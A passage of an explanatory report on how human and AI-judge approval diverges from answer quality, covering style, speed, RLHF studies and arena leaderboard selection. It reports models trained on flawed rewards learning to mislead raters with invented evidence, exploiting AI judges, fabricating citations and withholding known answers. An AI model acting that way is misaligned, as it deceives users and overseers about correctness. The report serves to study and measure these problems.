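The difference may depend on how long the answers already are. First answers in PRISM-X averaged about 300 characters, or a few sentences, so another 100 characters could easily add a useful point. Arena answers in Caoui's 2025 data averaged almost 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, so extra text is more likely to be padding. HUMAINE participants praised some models for thorough answers and criticised the same models for "walls of text". Prolific concludes that people reward information rather than words. That is plausible, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to a short or a long version of an otherwise equivalent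 answer.

Training can still lengthen answers. In PRISM-X, the trained models' first answers were about 355 characters long, compared with 306 for the original model, even though the old ratings used in training were of answers that models had been told to keep under 50 words. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled version lost much of its advantage over the original, but the personalised version kept a significant advantage, so length does not explain all of the gain.

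### Warmth

A friendly tone can make a chatbot both more satisfying and more helpful. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map with the help of a chatbot, which was friendly for half of them and direct for the rest. Satisfaction averaged 101.9 with the friendly chatbot and 95.9 with the direct one, on a scale from 19 to 133. People with the friendly chatbot also found the embassy more often (76% against 62%), so a developer who dismissed their higher satisfaction as an effect of charm would have rejected the chatbot that helped more.

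People in the experiment did not rate the friendly chatbot as significantly more natural or more helpful, even though they did better with it. A third group, who had written directions and no chatbot, found the embassy most often.

It is also unclear whether the friendly tone caused the better results, because the friendly chatbot repeated directions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. Changing a chatbot's tone without changing anything else is hard, as Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, which tested 13 styles on eight models. They asked each model for one style at a time, kept the length about the same, and had an AI judge compare the result with a neutral answer. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly answer made six of the eight models less professional. On average,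 asking for one style moved the win rate on another 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. Attempts to correct these side effects often weakened the intended style.

No people voted in that study, so it can't show which changes raters reward. Sycophancy and warmth are also hard to separate, although the study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that affirmation wins approval when the tone instructions are the same.

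### Speed

Speed provides the clearest case of approval unrelated to content, because the same text can arrive quickly or slowly. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used a natural experiment on Compar:IA, which began storing answers in March 2026 to save money. When someone entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the software randomly either requested a new answer or showed a stored one. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, typically over 4.3 seconds, while a stored answer typically filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

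For the same prompt, showing a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when shown gradually and when shown at once. These texts won 57% of the votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect, although the words were the same. Many of the prompts were short, common questions, so the effect may differ for other requests.

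The advantage seems to come from watching the answer appear, because extra waiting brought no detectable benefit. In 324,029 conversations where both answers appeared gradually, answers slowed by busy servers did not win more often. When the wait doubled, the share of people who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%, a loss that a vote between two slow answers doesn't measure.

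In a laboratory experiment, a pause before the answer did raise some ratings. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word. Ratings of thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay had no significant effect on their trust in the answers or on how they used the assistant. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who measured the time until the last word rather than the first.

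Slowness can also count against a model. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people rated slower virtual agents as less competent. Caoui found that Arena voters liked reasoning models less than the models' benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to the models' slow replies, but the Arena data contain no response times. Prolific also found reasoning models less popular than the quality of their answers would suggest, and attributed this to their careful, clinical manner. Neither Caoui nor Prolific tested these explanations.

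### Differences between raters

If people had very different tastes, an exploit that worked on some raters might fail on others. Prolific looked for such differences by comparing each person's ratings on the four dimensions with their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, almost all the ratings favoured the winner. In another 41%, the rater favoured the winner on some dimensions and rated the models equally on the rest. In the remaining 17%, the rater preferred the loser on at least one dimension, for example by trusting it more.

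A win rate counts all these votes equally, but people were less keen to use the winner again when they had preferred the loser in some respect (an average of 4.27 out of 5) than when they had not (4.52). These ways of judging are partly personal habits, since people who had judged in one way were about 2.7 times as likely as chance to do so again.

Separate ratings do not necessarily show what decided a vote. A single factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the four dimensions and the overall choice, which suggests that a good overall impression raises every score. Someone who likes a model's manner may therefore also rate its task performance highly.

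Prolific states that age, country, education and ethnicity together account for only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. The detailed result behind that figure covers only how much people wrote in optional comments, but styles of judgement were also almost unrelated to demographic group, with an association of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Small differences can still add up across thousands of votes. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher among Americans than among Britons, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models do better in Britain. Changing the mix of countries in a rating panel may therefore change the order of closely matched models.

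PRISM-X also suggests that people share most of their tastes. The version trained on each person's own ratings scored only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the version trained on everyone's. The two did not differ significantly when people ranked the models after a full conversation. Describing the user to the model made it less popular than the original, largely because its answers became shorter.

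Some features win votes by appealing to tastes that most raters share, such as a liking for flattery. Their effect is harder to remove because a larger or more varied panel averages out only individual quirks.

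## Can training make wrong answers more convincing to raters?

Training on ratings could make errors harder to notice, so that even raters who are trying to judge correctness accept more wrong answers. Researchers measure this with the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. This problem differs from a preference for warm or flattering answers, which people may still know are wrong.

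Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on ratings that Lambert describes.

### Checking raters against known answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (close to 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

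The team first trained a small model for each task to imitate good examples, then trained it further with a reward. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments in an earlier study, and another trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that raters usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

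Raters then judged answers from before and after this training. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version had produced an answer, and never judged the same question twice. Each comparison covered 250 questions.

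| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved.

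Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. If they had counted every wrong answer, the rate could have risen without the answers becoming more persuasive, because a newer version that had learned to solve the easy questions would make its remaining errors on hard ones, where raters are easier to fool. Each comparison included about 100 questions that both versions got wrong, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 7 points. Increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore hard to explain by chance, though their exact size is uncertain. Each comparison also involves a single trained model, and another training run might have produced a different result.

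The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three comparisons, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. The raters also did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540).

The raters' comments help explain why they were fooled. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The earlier version also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters caught easily. The trained version argued more consistently for its choice.

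After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. They usually ran three to five, and the programs often passed all of them. One program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but the rater judged it correct. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, and the rater found the error because the code was clearly laid out.

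Wen and colleagues also trained a version of each model using true correctness as the reward, and raters judged its answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the larger increases came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

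### How approval rises without correctness

If a share c of a variant's answers is correct, and raters accept a share T of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, then

approval = c × T + (1 − c) × F.

In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right both before and after training, and raters accept 80% of the right ones. If their false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they accept) is 41% before training, they accept 40 right answers and 20.5 wrong ones, or 60.5 in all. If the rate rises to 65% after training, they accept 40 right answers and 32.5 wrong ones, or 72.5 in all. Approval rises by 12 percentage points while accuracy stays at 50%.

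A real improvement could also raise approval to 72.5%, if the false positive rate stayed at 41% and the share of right answers rose from 50% to about 81%. Approval would rise 12 points in either case, so an A/B test that records only approval can't distinguish a much more accurate model from one that is only more convincing.

The published results allow a similar breakdown. If correctness stays the same, the change in approval is the number of extra wrong answers accepted plus the number of extra right answers accepted, and the change in the raters' error rate is the number of extra wrong answers accepted minus the number of extra right ones. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so almost all of the gain came from raters accepting more wrong programs. With the reward model trained on arena votes, wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the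 9.4-point gain.

The task-specific reward model did more damage than its 6-point gain in approval suggests. By the same calculation, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted by raters rose by 10.8 percentage points, while the share that were right and accepted fell by 4.8 points. Raters had become worse at recognising both right and wrong answers. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly.

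### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the effect. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their rerun produced a model that gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model never saw the story. It received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story. The model being trained did not see the whole story either, because the software cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer,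 it judged about 86 to 88% of them insufficient. So on most questions the model could only guess, though it could still learn to argue for its guess.

The original paper presents its training as standard practice, but a developer who noticed that the model was answering questions about text it had not seen would normally fix the problem before continuing.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, whose input can be much longer. They also had the model reason before answering, and wrote the reward model a prompt about weighing evidence and distrusting unverified quotations. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near 50%. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, which is also a large gain.)

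To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the story from the reward model and again gave the model in training a shortened version. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. They report no reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) even in this run. But they define it here as reward rising while accuracy falls, so a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat would not count.

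The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings, the reading task with the reward model trained on arena votes. The task-specific reward model was not given the story either, so the same objection probably applies to it. In the programming task, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there.

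They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody measured how often people would accept the model's wrong answers after the corrected training. Its 72% accuracy shows that this training taught it to answer better, but a model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more convincing.

The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design. They wanted to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long text, and noted that popular training software often shortens inputs. They stand by the description "unintended" because they neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, but they accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

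The reply is partly convincing, since real raters often approve claims without checking the source. But the critics point out that the paper never mentions that the reward model lacked the story. They add that human judges in the earlier study had help the reward model did not, such as a tool that verified quotations. Imitating a hurried supervisor also does not justify hiding most of the story from the model being supervised.

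The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on a reward with little connection to correctness can produce errors that fool people, even when they have the source text. But it is only weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary training, where the model can usually see the material it needs. The programming result has held up better than the reading results, but its reward came from two simple tests, not a model of human ratings.

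The faults in the training do not affect the method of measurement. A developer can give any two variants questions with known answers, hide from raters which variant wrote each answer, and compare approval with correctness. If approval rises much faster than correctness, the developer can check whether raters are accepting more mistakes by comparing the false positive rate, which is how often raters accept wrong answers, on the questions both variants got wrong.

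### Experiments with AI judges

Several later experiments replace the human raters with an AI judge, which makes the false positive rate easier to track throughout training. In the mathematics experiments below, the judges see the whole problem.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Accuracy on problems kept out of training first rose to 72.6%, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Continued training had taught the model to exploit the judge, even though it had first learned to give more correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same sequence in a different setup, and that including known answers for as few as 1% of prompts prevented the collapse in accuracy.

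Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model as a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed high for longer, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training on true correctness. The critic needed a word limit because it otherwise learned to win by writing at length, which the judge favoured.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. Models of three sizes answered school mathematics problems, judged their own answers and trained on the verdicts. Zhou kept accuracy low with an answer format that left little room for reasoning. For the smallest model, the share of all answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%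 for that model, from 44% to 93% for the middle one and from 60% to 89% for the largest. A control run that rewarded correct answers showed no such rise.

The wrong answers also fooled judge models not used in the training more often. A Llama model's false positive rate on them rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. Since the effect wasn't due only to one judge's quirks, it is more plausible that the answers would fool people too, although no people took part.

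Zhou also derives a limit: the approval rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, because those are the only answers a rater can approve by mistake. A model that is right half the time could be overrated by up to 50 percentage points, but one that is right 95% of the time by at most 5. When one of Zhou's models could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and its approval rate exceeded its accuracy by only 8.6 points. Developers therefore have most reason to worry about tasks that their model often fails.

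Better judges reduce the problem but do not remove it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on the same kind of mathematics, using 12 pairings of model and judge. Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With one weak judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The judge that was best at telling right answers from wrong ones did better, but its false positive rate still rose from about 20% to about 50%. It accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

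Rewarding true correctness raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge probably caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with this reward, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judges.

Making a judge stricter can lead models to withhold answers they know. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models trained on an AI judge's verdicts learned 7 to 19 wrong answers that the judge had rewarded per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions.

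One result from a setup close to Wen and colleagues' programming task points the other way. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on the same 250 problems with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 newer tests. Zhang fixed the plan in advance, including how large a loss would count as meaningful. The original tests accepted 2,821 programs that the newer tests would have rejected. About 48% of these programs were really wrong, and most of the rest would have been rejected because of quirks in the tests. Yet after 400 training steps, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems, well within the 1.5-point margin.

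The share of wrongly rewarded programs also did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same errors. In this case, the weak reward credited existing mistakes but did not teach the model to make more. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training. The result may also differ from those of the other experiments because a well-written argument can sway a judge but not a fixed set of tests.

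### Evidence from people and finished models

Finished models also fabricate evidence, as the models Wen and colleagues studied did. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from about 35% to 75% in models that had completed their later training stages. Three of the four base models fabricated less when asked. The study does not identify the reward responsible, and the trained models may simply be more obedient, supplying citations on request even when they cannot check them.

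A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested chatbots on 76,977 people in Britain and found that training on a reward model can make them more persuasive. The researchers trained the reward model to predict which messages would persuade people, then used it to make a small Llama model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. Because they were aiming for persuasion, the result doesn't show that a model becomes more persuasive by accident when a developer wants correct answers.

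To settle how large the effect is in ordinary training, researchers would need to repeat the human study with a model trained as Chandna and colleagues propose, giving both the model and the reward model the full text. They would then compare false positive rates before and after training, ideally over several training runs.

### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in real products. But they attribute those cases, such as the GPT-4o update, to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the annotator feedback that standard RLHF relies on.

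A developer can choose its annotators, give them instructions and source material, pay them for accuracy and have experts recheck some of their ratings without a time limit. But users usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, and nobody asks them to check the reply. An answer that invents a statistic to support the user's opinion might therefore get high ratings from users and low ratings from careful annotators.

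When satisfaction is the measure, a model can score higher while giving more misleading answers, as *Machine Bullshit* (2025) shows. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a test set in an online marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

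The two kinds of feedback overlap. Annotators with three minutes and a long passage can't check much either, and arena votes come from ordinary users even when developers treat them as training data from raters. The reward model that Chandna and colleagues retested was originally based on such votes, but the corrected version also had the full story and instructions to look for evidence. Their result is reassuring for developers whose raters can check answers in that way, but much less so for those who rely on thumbs-up clicks, because the person clicking often has nothing to check the answer against.

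## What happens when votes pick the best of many variants?

A developer can win more votes without further training by making many variants of a model and releasing the one voters like best. That variant may be better than the others, but it may also have won by chance or because its answers were more ingratiating. The practice became a public issue in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick.

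### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog, reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on the arena, then called LMArena. That score put it in second place. But it belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model Meta released for download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on the arena as of 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

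The arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with prompts, answers and votes, and the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* (2025) collects statements from both sides. The arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its own policies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that a Meta spokesperson had earlier called the experimental model a "chat optimized version" that also did well on the arena.

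The released version may still have been good despite its low rank. The Decoder notes that the gaps between models were often marginal, and older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Sonnet 3.7. Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain just part of its success. It also fell when analysts adjusted for sentiment. The votes don't show whether its answers were more or less correct than the released version's.

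### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried many versions on the arena before the launch. Between January and March 2025, they used a program to collect 5,864 contests from the site, asking the anonymous models who they were. From the replies, they attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on the arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong developer and the researchers could not identify 14 others. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the arena.

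A provider could see every private variant's score and publish only the score of the one it released. Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a single score. Suppose a variant has an 80% chance of scoring below 1210. Two equally good variants will both score below 1210 only 64% of the time, and ten will all score below it only 11% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any threshold, so the best score tends to rise with the number of variants, even if the variants are identical.

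The researchers then tried this on the arena. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200 to estimate how much a provider could gain from testing more variants. They report in one passage that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These can't both be right, since more variants should produce a larger gain. The second figure matches the appendix.

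### The arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the variants' scores are spread, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena simulated identical variants itself and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which it says fades as new votes come in after the release. It also rejects the charge of favouritism, because its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any provider could enter variants if there was capacity.

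The arena notes that the confidence intervals for the two copies of Aya Vision 8B overlap, and it is right that the pair proves little. The published intervals extend roughly 21 points either side of each score. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. The experiment illustrates that luck alone can lift a model past four rivals, but a single pair can't establish how much luck usually adds to a score.

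The two sides also disagree less about luck than it seems. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They estimate that the best of 50 identical variants would score 17.7 points too high, but their formula is rough and overestimates the effect. On average, the highest of 50 normally distributed scores is 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points here, which is close to the arena's figure of 11.

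The two sides disagree more about variants that really differ. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, picking the best of 50 gains about 56 points by the appendix's estimate, and almost all of that gain would remain however many people voted. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the arena replies that this gain is not a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". In a public statement quoted by The Decoder, the arena says it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people.

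The note is right that a lead which persists on fresh votes is not a statistical error. But a model's true score on the arena is only the score it would have with unlimited votes, and both accuracy and flattery can raise that score. So LMArena's further claim that any non-trivial gain "has to come from substantial model improvements" doesn't follow.

### Selecting luck and selecting appeal

In an invented example, a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant scores about 20 points too high. If the developer discards those votes and collects new ones for the winner, its expected lead over the average variant is zero.

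Now suppose the variants are still equally good but differ in surface appeal, such as warmth or the use of bold text. Their appeal varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of the luck of the vote. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the winner leads by about 28. Luck and appeal contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of the lead. Fresh votes would remove the half due to luck, but the winner would still lead by about 14 points despite being no better than the other variants.

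| How the 27 variants differ | Standard error of each score | Winner's first lead | Lead on fresh votes | Lead due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| In appeal | 10 | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| In appeal, with four times as many votes | 5 | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| In appeal and equally in quality | 10 | 35 | 23 | 12 |

Collecting more votes from the start makes the winner's score more accurate, but it also helps the developer find the most appealing variant. In the example, four times as many votes reduce the first lead from 28 points to 22 and increase the lasting part from 14 to 18. A larger test therefore protects well against picking a variant that won by luck, but not against picking one that won only because it appealed to raters.

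The last row of the table is more favourable to the arena. If the variants differ in quality as much as in appeal, the winner will on average be better as well as more appealing, so the arena's claim about selection is partly right. But the developer can't tell from the votes how many of the 23 points come from quality and how many from appeal. If the more appealing variants tended to be less accurate, selection could lower quality. To find out, the developer needs a held-out measure, such as a separate test of accuracy.

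Private testing can influence training as well as selection, because it supplies data. Singh and colleagues collected 19.4% of arena prompts when they entered three variants, up from 5.9% with one. Such prompts help a developer prepare for later votes, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

Researchers tested the effect of training on arena data by making three versions of a small model, replacing none, 30% or 70% of its usual training examples with examples from arena contests. On 500 prompts taken from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate against another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

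The large gain on arena prompts therefore came with no gain in tested knowledge. LMArena objects that no people voted in this experiment, so the results don't show how far arena scores would rise. MMLU is also a narrow check, because a model could become much better at following instructions without knowing more facts.

### Correcting for luck

Luck inflates the top score even when nobody tests variants in private, because the top score on a leaderboard is the highest of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full benchmark.

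The top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the scores of the two models tied for first, out of 173, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the correction.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A company can split its A/B tests the same way, choosing a variant with one group of users and estimating its lead with another.

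A provider can also exploit luck by publicly listing copies of one model under different names. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this can raise the provider's chance of coming first, even if every voter follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Each copy receives its own random set of votes, which gives the provider another chance at a lucky score. Adding a copy also changes the competition for every other model, but they prove that this effect is small when each pair of models has many votes. In simulations based on arena data, some models rose substantially with only one or a few copies.

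Under their remedy, each provider ranks its own models in advance. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both receive the lower score. Suppose a provider ranks its original model above a copy, and the votes give the original 1052 and the copy 1069. Both then count as 1052. If the original gets 1069 and the copy 1052, the scores stand. Either way, the provider's best score is the original's own score, so adding a copy can't raise it.

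Hays and colleagues also report that the arena's top model in early 2026 won only 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place, a gap of about 56 points. Luck worth 10 or 20 points could therefore move a model several places. If the gaps were similar in April 2025, luck can't plausibly account for the 30 places between the two versions of Maverick. Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters, and neither correction would remove that advantage, because both are meant to estimate the score that unlimited votes would give.

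### The arena's current rules

The arena has since tightened its rules on lucky scores and substituted models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy, and the version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, agrees with it on the points below. A provider may still test several variants before release if the system has room. Each variant normally stays until it has at least 1,000 votes, but the provider can withdraw it earlier. The arena reports the results to the provider privately and shares conversation data to help improve the model.

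If the provider then releases a tested model, the arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. In its 2025 reply, the arena planned to do this only for providers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would start about 22 points too high.

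A separate rule addresses what happened with Maverick. A provider that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per provider, and permanent publication of every variant's score. The policy includes neither. The arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests by the time it published *Celebrating Community Impact*, but readers of the leaderboard can't see how many variants a given model had to beat. Fresh votes make that number less important for judging whether a model's score is due to luck. The number would still be useful for judging appeal, because a model chosen from 27 variants has been selected much more strongly for what voters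 like than a model entered alone.

### Many launches in a row

Companies also select models over time, since they use each A/B test to decide whether a new version replaces the old one. There is an argument that this selection can't shape a model much, because a decision to launch or not supplies at most one bit of information, equivalent to one yes-or-no answer. Even choosing among 27 variants supplies less than five bits, whereas training can use thousands or millions of separate judgements.

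A small amount of information can have a large effect if the choices all favour the same trait. Suppose a company tests 50 updates, one after another, and launches only those that win. Each update changes the model's appeal by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the tests were perfect, each update would add 4 points on average, counting a rejected update as zero. If each measured difference had a standard error of 10 points, the average would be 2.8. At that rate, the model would gain about 141 points after 50 tests, enough to win 69% of votes against the original. The tests would have supplied at most 50 bits of information.

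The example probably exaggerates what happens to a large chatbot. At 2.8 points each, the five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year would have added only 14 points, though smaller changes may have their own tests. The gains may also stop, since Naveed and Fain found no significant rise in satisfaction when they made a model more sycophantic than its default. Selection also has little effect if the updates hardly differ in appeal.

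The one-bit argument fails altogether when a company trains on data from the users of each version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions and released 8 of them to the public from July 2024 onwards. Its stated goal was engagement, divided into breadth and depth.

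After each launch, the team collected conversations and had paid annotators pick the more engaging of two answers. It trained reward models on those choices, and trained other models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The team used these models to help choose training examples for the next version, and used the annotators' preferences to guide its reinforcement learning. It then compared the new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test. The test may have supplied one bit of information, but millions of conversations had already influenced the new version.

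Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, seven or more would have raised it only about 3.5% of the time. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These figures are likely to be somewhat too high because each is the largest of several estimates.

To reduce the influence of surface features, Nie and colleagues filtered the pairs of answers for differences in length and number of emoji before training the reward model. The rate at which the models followed instructions also rose over the project, from 59.2% to 84.8%, so the gains were not confined to engagement. Meta wanted engagement, so the increase counts as success by its own target. A company that wanted its users to be better informed or less lonely could run the same process and see the same rise in engagement without getting any closer to its goal.

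## Can style be subtracted from the votes?

Meta filtered its training data to limit the influence of length and emoji. An arena can instead keep every vote and use style control to adjust the ratings afterwards.

### How the adjustment works

The simplest case has one feature, such as bold text. The analyst counts the bold phrases in each answer and subtracts B's count from A's. Dividing by the standard deviation of this difference across all votes puts it on a common scale. The result, d, joins the models' scores, s and t, in the Bradley–Terry formula:

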